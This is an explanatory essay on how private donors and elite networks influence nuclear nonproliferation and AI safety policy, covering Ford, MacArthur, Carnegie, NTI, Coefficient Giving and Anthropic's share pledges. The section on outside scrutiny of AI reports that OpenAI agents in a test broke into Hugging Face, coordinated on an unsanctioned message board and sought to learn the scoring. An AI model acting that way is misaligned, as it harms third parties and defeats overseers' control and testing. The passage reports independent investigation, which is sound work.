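# Wealthy donors and elite networks in nuclear nonproliferation and AI safety policy

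## How private money reaches nuclear and AI policy

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons, and the materials and knowledge for making them, from spreading to more states or groups. AI safety policy consists of the laws, rules and government programmes that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Governments make policy in both fields, but private donors pay for much of the independent research and advocacy on nuclear weapons and most of it on AI safety. A donor is a person, foundation or company that gives money for policy work without buying a product. There are few large donors, and some of them know the officials who make policy.

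The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has had money and connections from the start. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, created it in 2001. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, later ran it for eight years. In AI safety, the main grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving, so the two fields share at least one large donor.

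### Who decides, and where outsiders come in

The president has primary authority over American nuclear policy, negotiates treaties, and alone can order the launch of a nuclear weapon. The National Security Council staff in the White House turns the departments' views into policy options. The State Department conducts diplomacy. The Energy Department, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, maintains the warheads and helps other countries guard or remove dangerous material. Congress approves the funding and writes sanctions laws, and a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

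AI policy is made in more places than nuclear policy, with no settled chain of decision-making. White House advisers draft executive orders. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Congress holds hearings and considers bills, and several states have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose more about their systems. A donor interested in AI therefore has more places to seek influence, including state governments.

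In both fields, outsiders usually take part before a decision, while officials are still learning about a question or drafting options, and afterward, when an agency has to carry out what others decided. They are seldom present for the decision itself. Congressional aides cover many subjects and need witnesses, briefings and sometimes draft text. An official with a week to write an options paper will rely on existing analysis.

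### The channels

The simplest channel is the research grant. In January 2026 the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a pool of foundations, awarded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $600,000 to study whether anyone could verify compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the study's backers as Carnegie itself, Longview Philanthropy and "Other Funder(s)". AI grants can be far larger. Coefficient Giving is paying Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years.

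Donors can also pay for people to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, supports specialists in AI and biotechnology while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress on similar fellowships since 1973. The host office directs the fellow's work, but the sponsor helps choose the fellows. Grants to outside groups can also lead to government hires. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy builds technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire the people who have it.

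Donors also pay for track-two dialogue, meetings between people from rival states who are not government officials. In October 2025 NTI and two partner organisations held a workshop in Beijing on nuclear "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks that nobody can use its nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. Moniz and Nunn led the American side, and on the same trip they met senior officials of the Chinese foreign ministry and the Communist Party. NTI separately briefed the US ambassador to China. The following month the Chinese government published an arms control document with language on preventing unauthorised or accidental launch. NTI presents this language as a reflection of its progress, though the only evidence for that is the similar wording and the timing.

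Some outsiders hold seats on official advisory bodies, where they have no vote on policy but officials regularly hear their views. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary of defence. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, cited that experience when Fontaine joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help the company keep to its public mission. Fontaine's think tank also received $317,500 in the consortium's January 2026 round to study how a crisis with Russia might lead to nuclear use.

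Donors can also try to influence who holds office by spending on elections. Public First Action, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, has ties to two super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit), one Democratic and one Republican, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as campaign money, but when Anthropic (2026) announced the second, it stated that neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. Both descriptions are partly right, because the restriction applies to Anthropic's money, but a group that receives $40 million for public education can put more of its other donors' money into campaigns. Nuclear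 groups do much less of this. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) names only two nuclear-focused organisations that engaged in this kind of political giving or lobbying.

Personal acquaintance is harder to document than grants, and overlapping appointments are the closest thing to a record of it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, co-chaired a 2025 task force on nuclear proliferation with Moniz and Meghan O'Sullivan of Harvard. Its members included two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Stephen Hadley, and a former acting director of the CIA. In January 2026 Cuéllar joined the same Anthropic trust as Fontaine (Anthropic 2026). Such people form an elite network, meaning a set of rich, senior or expert people who know one another and can reach officials through those acquaintances. Shared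 appointments show that they had this access, but not whether they used it or what resulted.

### Paying, meeting, persuading, deciding

Arguments about donor influence often treat four separate events as one: a donor pays for work, someone meets an official, the official changes their mind, and a government acts.

Donors supported NTI, which joined with the Carnegie Endowment and Harvard's Belfer Center to bring together the 13 members of the proliferation task force for nearly a year. The organisers then briefed senior US officials, senators and committee staff from both parties, and officials in Europe. The briefings gave them access, meaning the chance to put a case to people who make or draft policy. Showing persuasion would require evidence that a listener changed their view, or gave the subject more weight, because of a briefing. Even a persuaded listener might lack the power to act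 or have other priorities.

NTI campaigned in Nevada against a return to explosive nuclear testing. It commissioned a poll and assembled a coalition that included the Nevada Resort Association and the Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce. In 2025 the state legislature unanimously passed a resolution urging the federal government to keep its moratorium on tests. But the unanimous vote may mean that few legislators needed persuading, and only the federal government can resume testing.

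Persuasion is the hardest of the four to observe. Payments appear in grant lists and tax filings, and decisions appear in statutes and orders. Toma directed the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, and wanted more donors to enter the field, but concedes that much of the evidence for policy success would be "based on correlation not causation". Toma adds that few politicians would readily admit that lobbying changed their minds about a treaty.

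### The vehicles donors use

Under American law, donors can give through several legal forms, which differ in how much political activity they allow, how quickly the money must be distributed, and what must be disclosed to the public.

- A private foundation, such as the MacArthur Foundation, usually draws its money from one family or company, must pay out roughly 5 per cent of its assets each year, and may not back candidates or, with narrow exceptions, lobby.
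- A public charity, such as NTI or the nuclear grantmaker Ploughshares, raises money from many sources and may do a limited amount of lobbying, but it too must stay out of elections.
- A donor-advised fund is an account inside a public charity: the donor takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, with no yearly minimum.
- A limited liability company is an ordinary private firm that its owner can use for grants, investments or politics, without the tax advantages of a charity.
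- An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, may lobby without limit and take some part in elections, and it can usually keep its donors' names private. Public First Action is one.
- A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them, and it must report its donors.

Tax treatment favours some of these over others. Gifts to charities are deductible, while lobbying and donations to political committees are not. Toma gives this as part of the reason nuclear donors have kept to research and education. A company with several aims may prefer to give through a firm, which has more freedom than a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that its new Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company so that it can switch between forms of giving. The company has ruled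 out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts.

### How much money there is

Toma's nuclear figures come from the Peace and Security Funders Group's database. A question on a forecasting site, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, gives secondhand yearly totals from the group's funding map. The best current figures for AI safety are self-reported by the funder Coefficient Giving in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The figure for the nuclear consortium's launch funding comes from Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025).

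| Money | Period | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear: all private philanthropy | Yearly, on 2014–2020 data | About $47 million | Toma |
| Nuclear: MacArthur Foundation alone | Yearly average, 2014–2020 | About $15 million | Toma |
| Nuclear: all private philanthropy | 2018 | $83.7 million | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* |
| Nuclear: all private philanthropy | 2021 | $27.2 million | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* |
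| Nuclear: consortium, launch pledges | April 2025 | Up to $10.2 million | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| Nuclear: consortium, first awards | January 2026 | $5.44 million | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| AI safety: Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving |
| AI safety: Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| AI safety: Coefficient Giving | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving |

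Nuclear funding varies so much from year to year that the average can mislead. The total nearly doubled between 2016 and 2018, then fell by two thirds in three years. Some of this variation may be bookkeeping, because foundations often commit several years' money at once and report it late. But the long-term decline is real. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a MacArthur official's count that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations left the field in the 2000s. MacArthur announced in July 2021 that it would leave too, having concluded that its goal of halting production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating stocks by 2025 was out of reach. It gave a final $30 million to ease the transition. In Ploughshares' *2025 Annual Report*, its president, Emma Belcher, still called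 the field's funding "dangerously low relative to the risks".

The consortium is an attempt to stop the decline in nuclear funding. Carnegie, which has since renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, runs it and promised up to $4 million over two years. Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor joined at the start. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, explain that members share applications and can match one another's money, but each makes its own decisions. The first call drew nearly 500 applications and led to 12 awards, about one for every forty applications. Spread over two years, the launch pledges come to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give, and the members might have spent part of that on nuclear work anyway.

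AI safety funding, by contrast, has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to it in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution, roughly equals everything Carnegie's nuclear programme awarded between 1983 and April 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Some of these commitments will take years to spend, and they cover technical research, security and building up the field, so they do not measure Coefficient Giving's policy spending. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that its giving across all causes, from global health to farm animals, was over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

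The speed of funding decisions matters as well as the sums. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. Nuclear researchers who enter the consortium's open call go through a formal competition for awards averaging about $450,000.

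Several other donors matter in AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has relied largely on a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. Longview funds both AI and nuclear work. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity attached to the maker of ChatGPT, lists "AI resilience" among its main areas and has far more wealth than any of these.

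Government spending dwarfs private money in the nuclear field. Toma compares philanthropy's tens of millions with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends on nuclear forces, a ratio of more than a thousand to one. The Energy Department's nonproliferation programme is a closer comparison, and at roughly $2.5 billion a year it is still some fifty times larger than private giving was before MacArthur left. Lockheed Martin spent $12.8 million in 2020 on lobbying about defence in general, nearly as much as MacArthur's yearly nuclear grants.

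Public funding for AI safety is smaller than private funding. Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain started its equivalent in 2023 with £100 million. Coefficient Giving alone now commits more than either. AI companies raise far larger sums. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

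### What the Anthropic listing changes

That sale put a market price on a large amount of stock promised to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates three pools. The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of Anthropic, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company's matching gifts, up to three shares for each one, would add about $53 billion. Both estimates assume a price of $95 a share. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their holdings, about $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic, in its own filing, calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

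The value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match depends on the company's share price. Together they were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Canelakes calculates that they were worth about $144 billion at the 23 November close of $87.64. Most of the money is also not yet available. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Gifts to donor-advised funds can stay there longer.

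Nobody knows how much of the new AI wealth will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that charities for global health, poor households and wild animals are all preparing for a share. Berger expects this wealth to produce about $40 billion of giving a year across all causes if donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. Even 2 per cent of that would nearly double Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety commitments for 2026.

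Donors who hold Anthropic stock also have a financial interest in a company that AI safety policy would regulate. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early, moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them. Stan cites Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The argument applies better to future donations than to past ones, since Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook. It also applies less once donors have sold their shares and put the proceeds elsewhere, which most of Anthropic's staff and founders cannot do until the lock-ups end.

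## The view that private donors do what governments and companies will not

In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon argues that "arms control cannot succeed without philanthropic support." Krepon co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that MacArthur and Carnegie helped fund. He admits that people like him could not have made a career in the field without such money.

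The argument rests on incentives. A government department pays for research that helps it carry out its policies, and has little reason to fund research that might show a policy is mistaken. A company pays for work that improves its products or helps sell them. Neither has much reason to study a danger that no one is yet responsible for, or to criticise a programme with powerful backers. A foundation has no weapons programme to defend and no election to win, so it can pay for such work years before anyone needs the results.

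Defenders of this view stress different parts of it. Carnegie points to scholarship and to the meetings where scholars and legislators got to know each other. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Alexandra Toma argued that the field's donors "punch above their weight" by pooling their efforts. Alexander Berger argues that donors can build expertise before regulators need it.

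Krepon gives credit mainly to MacArthur and Carnegie, with Ploughshares joining them in 1981, for a list of achievements, some of which predate the foundations' work in the field. The list starts with the theory of arms control in the early 1960s and includes the first plans for nonproliferation under President Johnson, but Carnegie's nuclear programme dates from 1983 and MacArthur's from 1984. Much of the earlier private money in the field came from the Ford Foundation, which paid for an arms control study group at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s.

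### Ford and the university centres

Ford's larger investment came a decade later. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, worried that the arms control experts of the Second World War generation would leave no successors. McGeorge Bundy shared the worry and could act on it as head of the Ford Foundation, which he had run since 1966. Before that, he had been a dean at Harvard and then President Kennedy's national security adviser.

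*University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (Evangelista 2025) recounts a Harvard legend that Doty and Bundy sketched the idea for the Ford Foundation's university arms control grants on a napkin in Aspen, over a pitcher of martinis. The rest of the story is better documented. Bundy convened a panel of consultants, and based on its report, Ford's board set aside $4.5 million in March 1973 for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard received $3 million and Cornell $400,000 over five years. MIT, Stanford and a graduate institute in Geneva received grants at about the same time.

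Harvard used the money to set up what is now the Belfer Center. It supported eleven fellows in the first year and more than 400 over the next 25 years. In 1977 Ford gave another $4 million, partly as a permanent endowment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*. At Cornell, Ford's money enlarged an existing programme, which the chemist Franklin Long had started in 1970.

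The US government had paid for university work on security before the Ford Foundation did, some of it secretly through the CIA. Ford paid openly, and it funded training as well as research. It is less clear that only a private donor could have done so, since European governments supported peace research institutes in Oslo, Stockholm, Frankfurt and elsewhere from the 1960s. American governments made a political choice not to set up anything similar.

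The Ford story is also the best evidence for the common complaint that donors fund their friends. Two thirds of the 1973 money went to Harvard, where Bundy had been dean. Steven Miller, a long-serving member of the Harvard centre, wrote in an internal history that the programme moved quickly because Bundy made it a personal priority and "avoided the normal Foundation procedures and bureaucracy". Evangelista, who teaches at Cornell, refers to "McGeorge Bundy-style nepotism". The panel and the board vote were some check on Bundy, and Harvard was an obvious candidate on its merits. But Bundy saved time by skipping the procedures that give a stranger with a better proposal a hearing.

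Bundy's personal preferences also affected what the Ford Foundation funded. As national security adviser, he had opposed informal contacts between American and Soviet scientists when they were proposed by Leo Szilard, a physicist with little respect for official channels. At Ford, he funded similar meetings run by more established scientists.

The Ford Foundation tried to ensure that the work it funded would continue after it lost interest in the subject. In 1978 it offered Cornell a $500,000 endowment on condition that the university add $250,000 and then contribute at least $30,000 a year, rising over time. Cornell accepted but, according to Evangelista, never paid the yearly contribution, and nobody at Ford enforced the agreement after the foundation had turned to other subjects.

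### MacArthur and unwelcome research

MacArthur's programme began in 1984 under Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In her seven years as director, it gave $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of about $200,000. Recipients included Harvard, Cornell and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Adams also brought in anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars, whom defence planners seldom consulted.

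Some of the physicists whom MacArthur supported were also antinuclear activists. Experts at Cornell argued that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, was unworkable and dangerous, and organised a boycott with colleagues in Illinois. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top 20 departments had pledged not to work on it. The Pentagon would probably not have paid for that expertise. Most signatories had presumably never received a MacArthur grant, though, so the foundation can claim credit for some of the organisers' knowledge but not for the size of the protest.

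Governments do sometimes fund research that produces unwelcome findings. The political scientist Jason Lyall had a grant from Minerva, a Pentagon programme for social science, and found that airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq were associated with more frequent and more lethal insurgent attacks. But what happened next supports the defenders of private funding. After one briefing, audience members asked Lyall to run the analysis in nearly real time so that the Air Force could use the predictable reprisals to find targets. Lyall refused. Separately, the Pentagon froze Lyall's permission to use declassified data for almost a year after WikiLeaks published secret documents on the wars. In 2025 the Trump administration ended Minerva.

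Donors also limit what they will support. In 2015 Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher asked MacArthur, the field's largest donor, to continue their project on eliminating nuclear weapons. The staff told them to study "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers" instead. Abolition was an unpopular cause, and MacArthur would not pay for research on it. Researchers also sometimes produce critical work before a foundation funds them. Cornell's study of the American bombing of Indochina came out in 1972, before Ford had given the programme any money, and military academies later assigned it to their students.

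### Carnegie and the Nunn-Lugar law

Defenders of philanthropy most often cite the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States has paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons since 1991. Soskis (2013) collected and cross-checked the participants' accounts in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, which Open Philanthropy later put on its website.

In August 1991 Senator Sam Nunn was at a conference in Budapest when news came that plotters had detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Nunn told Russia Matters that Carnegie had sponsored the conference. He then went to Moscow, asked Gorbachev who had controlled the nuclear weapons during the coup, and got evasive answers. That autumn he and Representative Les Aspin added a provision to the defence bill combining humanitarian aid with help securing weapons. Other members of Congress attacked it as aid to an enemy, the White House gave little support,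 and by mid-November the two had withdrawn it.

Foundations were already paying for work on this problem. In 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years for research that included cooperation with Moscow on nuclear security. Carnegie supported a study at the Harvard centre that Ford had set up. The study's lead author, Ashton Carter, described how control of the Soviet arsenal could fail if the country broke apart.

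David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, knew the researchers and the senators. On 19 November 1991, six days after the defeat, he brought Carter and two colleagues to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator with influence on foreign policy. Carter briefed them, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a new bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. By the end of the month the Senate had voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend $500 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons, and President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 12 December. By the end of 2009, according to Lugar's count, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles.

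Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) says the Harvard study "led to the development" of the law. *Our History*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes further and calls the law "a direct result of our work". Both organisations have an interest in claiming credit. Nunn's account is better evidence. He told a White House forum in the 1990s that Carter's report had "an astounding effect", years before he co-founded NTI, which Carnegie later funded.

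But in the same speech Nunn traced his concern to a 1975 tour of American nuclear bases in Germany, where he heard that some of the men guarding the weapons were on drugs. So the foundations did not give him the idea. His staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar plan when Carter arrived. Soviet officials had also asked for help in Washington that autumn, and Lugar later gave much of the credit to their warnings.

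Senators who had rejected one proposal accepted a similar one within weeks of hearing the briefing, but too much else changed in those weeks to safely credit the briefing with the reversal. Nunn had gained a Republican partner, and the new bill concentrated on weapons, which made it harder to attack as foreign aid. Soskis concludes that Nunn might well have passed something like it without the foundations, but almost certainly later. A delay could have been harmful, since the Soviet Union ceased to exist that December. Soskis leaves open whether Carter's team could have done the study with Harvard's own money.

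The private contribution was a worked-out plan when the White House was not asking for one, and years of meetings that had made the people involved comfortable with each other. One of Carter's former colleagues told a researcher that, without those earlier relationships, the experts' ideas and the senators' skill "may never have connected at all". Several members of the network soon moved into government. Perry, one of the colleagues Hamburg had brought along, became secretary of defence, and Carter ran the programme at the Pentagon. Jane Wales, who had funded Carter's work while at Carnegie, joined the National Security Council staff, according to the Department of Defense.

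### Vinca

In the Vinca case, a private organisation paid part of the price of a deal between governments. The Vinca institute, outside Belgrade, held 48 kilograms of fresh, highly enriched uranium, which American officials described as enough for two and a half bombs. *Project Vinca* (Bleek, 2003), which draws on interviews with many of the officials involved, says that estimate assumed a sophisticated design and that the uranium was barely enough for one crude bomb. William Potter, director of a nonproliferation research centre in California, had been urging the Clinton administration to act since the 1990s. A senior official left a message with Potter's assistant that anyone expecting the issue to be added to talks on Kosovo "must be smoking something strong".

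After the fall of Slobodan Milošević, Debra Cagan of the State Department took up the problem. The Yugoslav side would not give up the fresh uranium unless someone also helped with 2.4 tons of spent reactor fuel, which was a safety and environmental hazard but much less of a bomb risk. NTI had already considered dealing with Vinca on its own, but Cagan had told it to stay away. In July 2001 she called again, asked NTI for $5 million towards the spent fuel, and wanted an answer within a week.

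Laura Holgate, the NTI vice president who took the call, asked why the government could not pay, and Ted Turner asked the same when the board's executive committee met by telephone. Cagan answered that federal money for this purpose could go only to material that posed a weapons threat, and NTI agreed to pay.

The plan stalled after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Nunn twice telephoned Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, to keep it going. In February 2002 two American negotiators offered Belgrade $700,000 for the uranium, under orders not to discuss a wider package, and left after two days without a deal. Holgate then flew in from Moscow to confirm NTI's pledge, and within days the Serbian science minister agreed in principle. NTI routed its money through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which added about $2 million. In the early hours of 22 August a convoy,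 protected by two decoy convoys and 1,200 armed guards, took the uranium to Belgrade airport, and a plane flew it to Russia.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Commits $5 Million To Help Secure Vulnerable Nuclear Weapons Material* (2002), the US government had no authority to pay for spent fuel work. The State Department publicly agreed and called the donation key to the project's success, as quoted in Dawn's *US to remove uranium from 16 countries*. Some of its officials later contradicted this. The department had a fund it could legally use despite other provisions of law, but officials feared setting a precedent and draining a small budget. One official told Bleek that the government could "absolutely" have paid, but probably not in time. Holgate was "absolutely flabbergasted" to hear senior officials tell congressional staff that they had all the authority and money they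 needed.

NTI's money therefore sped up the deal and got around officials who did not want to use the powers they had. This was very valuable if thieves might otherwise have reached the uranium first. But a donor who fills a gap also makes it easier for the government to leave it unfilled. NTI wanted Congress to give agencies clearer authority for such deals, and the officials' assurances that they did not need it made this harder to achieve.

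Some State Department officials were uneasy about the arrangement and tried to keep NTI out of the talks. One told Bleek that moving bomb material was no business for a private organisation. *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* (Kerr 2002) reports that, within days of the operation, an NTI staff member said NTI supported more such removals but was unlikely to take part in them. The next removal, from Romania in September 2003, had US government funding.

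### Buffett and the fuel bank

A country that buys reactor fuel from abroad may worry that suppliers will cut it off for political reasons, and may build its own enrichment plant as insurance. The same plant can make material for bombs. An international reserve of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for reactors but not for weapons, would give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

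The idea of an international uranium fuel bank was old but lacked a first backer. Nunn recalled in Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low enriched uranium* that it began to look practical to him in 2005, after discussions with the head of the IAEA. That March, he called the investor Warren Buffett, whom he knew, from Vienna, according to BuzzFeed News' *The World’s First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*. Buffett agreed to contribute $50 million if others contributed $100 million.

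The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) made the offer public in 2006 on two conditions: IAEA member states had to raise $100 million, and the agency had to approve the bank. Member states met the first condition in 2009, and the agency approved the bank in 2010. NTI lists the other contributors as the European Union, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In a message to a signing ceremony in Kazakhstan, Buffett said he was patient but noted that he was 84. The bank opened in October 2019, thirteen years after the pledge.

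Governments could afford the fuel bank, since they supplied two thirds of the money. Buffett helped by going first and making his offer conditional, so each government knew its money would be matched and no country would own the scheme. A single government making the same offer might have looked as though it wanted control of other countries' fuel. It is much harder to know whether the bank has prevented anything, because a country may decide against enrichment for many reasons. A country that wants the option of a bomb will not be satisfied with guaranteed reactor fuel.

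### Paying for outside scrutiny of AI

Donors to AI safety make a similar argument about testing and investigation. AI companies examine their own systems, but outsiders have good reason to want an independent assessment. The United States and Britain have public testing bodies, but the American one has had a small budget. Donors have therefore funded nonprofits that study how AI systems misbehave.

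In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Stan reports that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the two outside organizations that OpenAI brought in to examine the incident.

Outside investigation did produce facts the public could use. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers. This suggests that the test's setup helped provoke the attack, which matters for prevention.

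Nobody can assemble a team for this kind of work in a week, because the investigators need years of experience studying how AI agents behave. Before the incident, few customers would have paid for that research. Donor funding for it is close to what Carnegie did for Carter, and is the defenders' best AI example so far.

Redwood's investigation at OpenAI is a weaker example than the nuclear cases in one respect, which is that Redwood had access because OpenAI invited it. American air crash investigators, by contrast, have a legal right to examine the wreckage, whatever the airline thinks of them. A grant can free an investigator from needing the company's fees, but a company that disliked one investigation could still choose different people for the next. Only a government can compel a company to open its records and accept investigators it did not choose. Donors' own stakes in AI companies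 also raise doubts about how independent such groups are.

### When the largest donor leaves

A field that relies on a few donors can lose much of its income when one donor's board decides to stop giving. The MacArthur Foundation made nuclear security one of its "big bets" in 2015 and was giving about $20 million a year. According to Inside Philanthropy, it decided to stop funding the field in late 2020, some months before the news spread widely in 2021. The foundation's assets had grown with the stock market, and it was not short of money.

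The foundation's evaluation of the programme, which Evangelista quotes, found that the numbers of nuclear-armed countries and nuclear weapons had not changed significantly since 2015, and that the international system of nuclear controls had become "considerably weaker". The evaluators saw no clear path from the grants to the foundation's goals.

Krepon thought this was the wrong test. He argued that large problems need managing year after year, and that each year without a nuclear disaster is a success for the people who work to prevent one. He noted that MacArthur was moving on to homelessness, which would also persist. Mitchel Wallerstein, who had once run MacArthur's international grantmaking, agreed in a reply to the post about the "shortsightedness" of the decision.

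Both tests are poor. MacArthur judged its grants by the size of the world's arsenals, which $20 million a year could never have controlled. By Krepon's standard, only a nuclear disaster could count against the grants, so a donor could not tell good ones from bad. A fairer test would be whether grantees had useful work ready when officials needed it, as Carter did in 1991. The foundation credited its grantees with "credible policy solutions" and with keeping channels open between governments, but still ended the programme.

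The MacArthur Foundation withdrew gradually from the nuclear field, with final grants running through 2023. The first $21.3 million went to 28 organisations. The foundation wanted new voices in the field and a network to challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence. It turned to Harvard's Managing the Atom project for the network. MacArthur had already given the project more than $20 million since 1987.

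No single donor has taken MacArthur's place. Carnegie is now the largest private funder of nuclear security, with more than 600 grants since the 1980s. In October 2025 it announced $3.2 million for seven projects on how new technologies affect nuclear risk (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). One $500,000 grant to the Arms Control Association and two partners is for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. The seven grants and the first awards from the consortium Carnegie leads total about $8.6 million, less than half of what MacArthur was giving each year before it left.

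Donors that fund both nuclear and AI work, such as Longview and Coefficient Giving, spread the risk across more boards, though several of them get their money from the same circle of wealthy people in technology. Government funding would not necessarily be steadier. In March 2025 the Trump administration sent a late-night email dismissing most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress created in 1984 and had funded since.

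## The view that donors decide which questions are asked

A sincere donor who never asks a researcher to change a word can still decide what a field studies, because grants largely determine who can make a career in it. Krepon admitted that people like him could not have had careers without foundation money, and he took this as a reason for foundations to keep giving. Critics see this dependence as the problem. Someone whose question interests no funder usually finds other work, and researchers in the field never have to respond to them. Perspective filtering is this effect of donors on which people and questions get funded, which can occur even when no grantee changes a view.

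### Parmar and the foundations

Inderjeet Parmar, a political scientist who teaches in Britain, makes a historical version of this argument in his book *Foundations of the American Century* (2012), which covers the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations from the 1930s to the war on terror. In *The Power Elite*, a review of the book, Sackley (2014) picks out three claims. The foundations belonged to a small and uniform East Coast establishment that ran foreign policy. In the 1930s and 1940s they helped turn elite opinion away from isolationism. After the war they built networks of scholars and officials in many countries, which drew foreign elites toward Washington's view of the world.

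Parmar shows that Rockefeller and Carnegie trustees came from the same universities, law firms and company boards as the officials who made foreign policy, and that people moved between the two groups. He also describes programmes that encouraged foreign guests to speak candidly, such as the Salzburg Seminar and a Harvard summer school led by Henry Kissinger. Parmar draws on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who thought that ruling groups stay in power partly by getting others to accept their ideas as common sense. Seminars may be better at winning that acceptance if they welcome argument.

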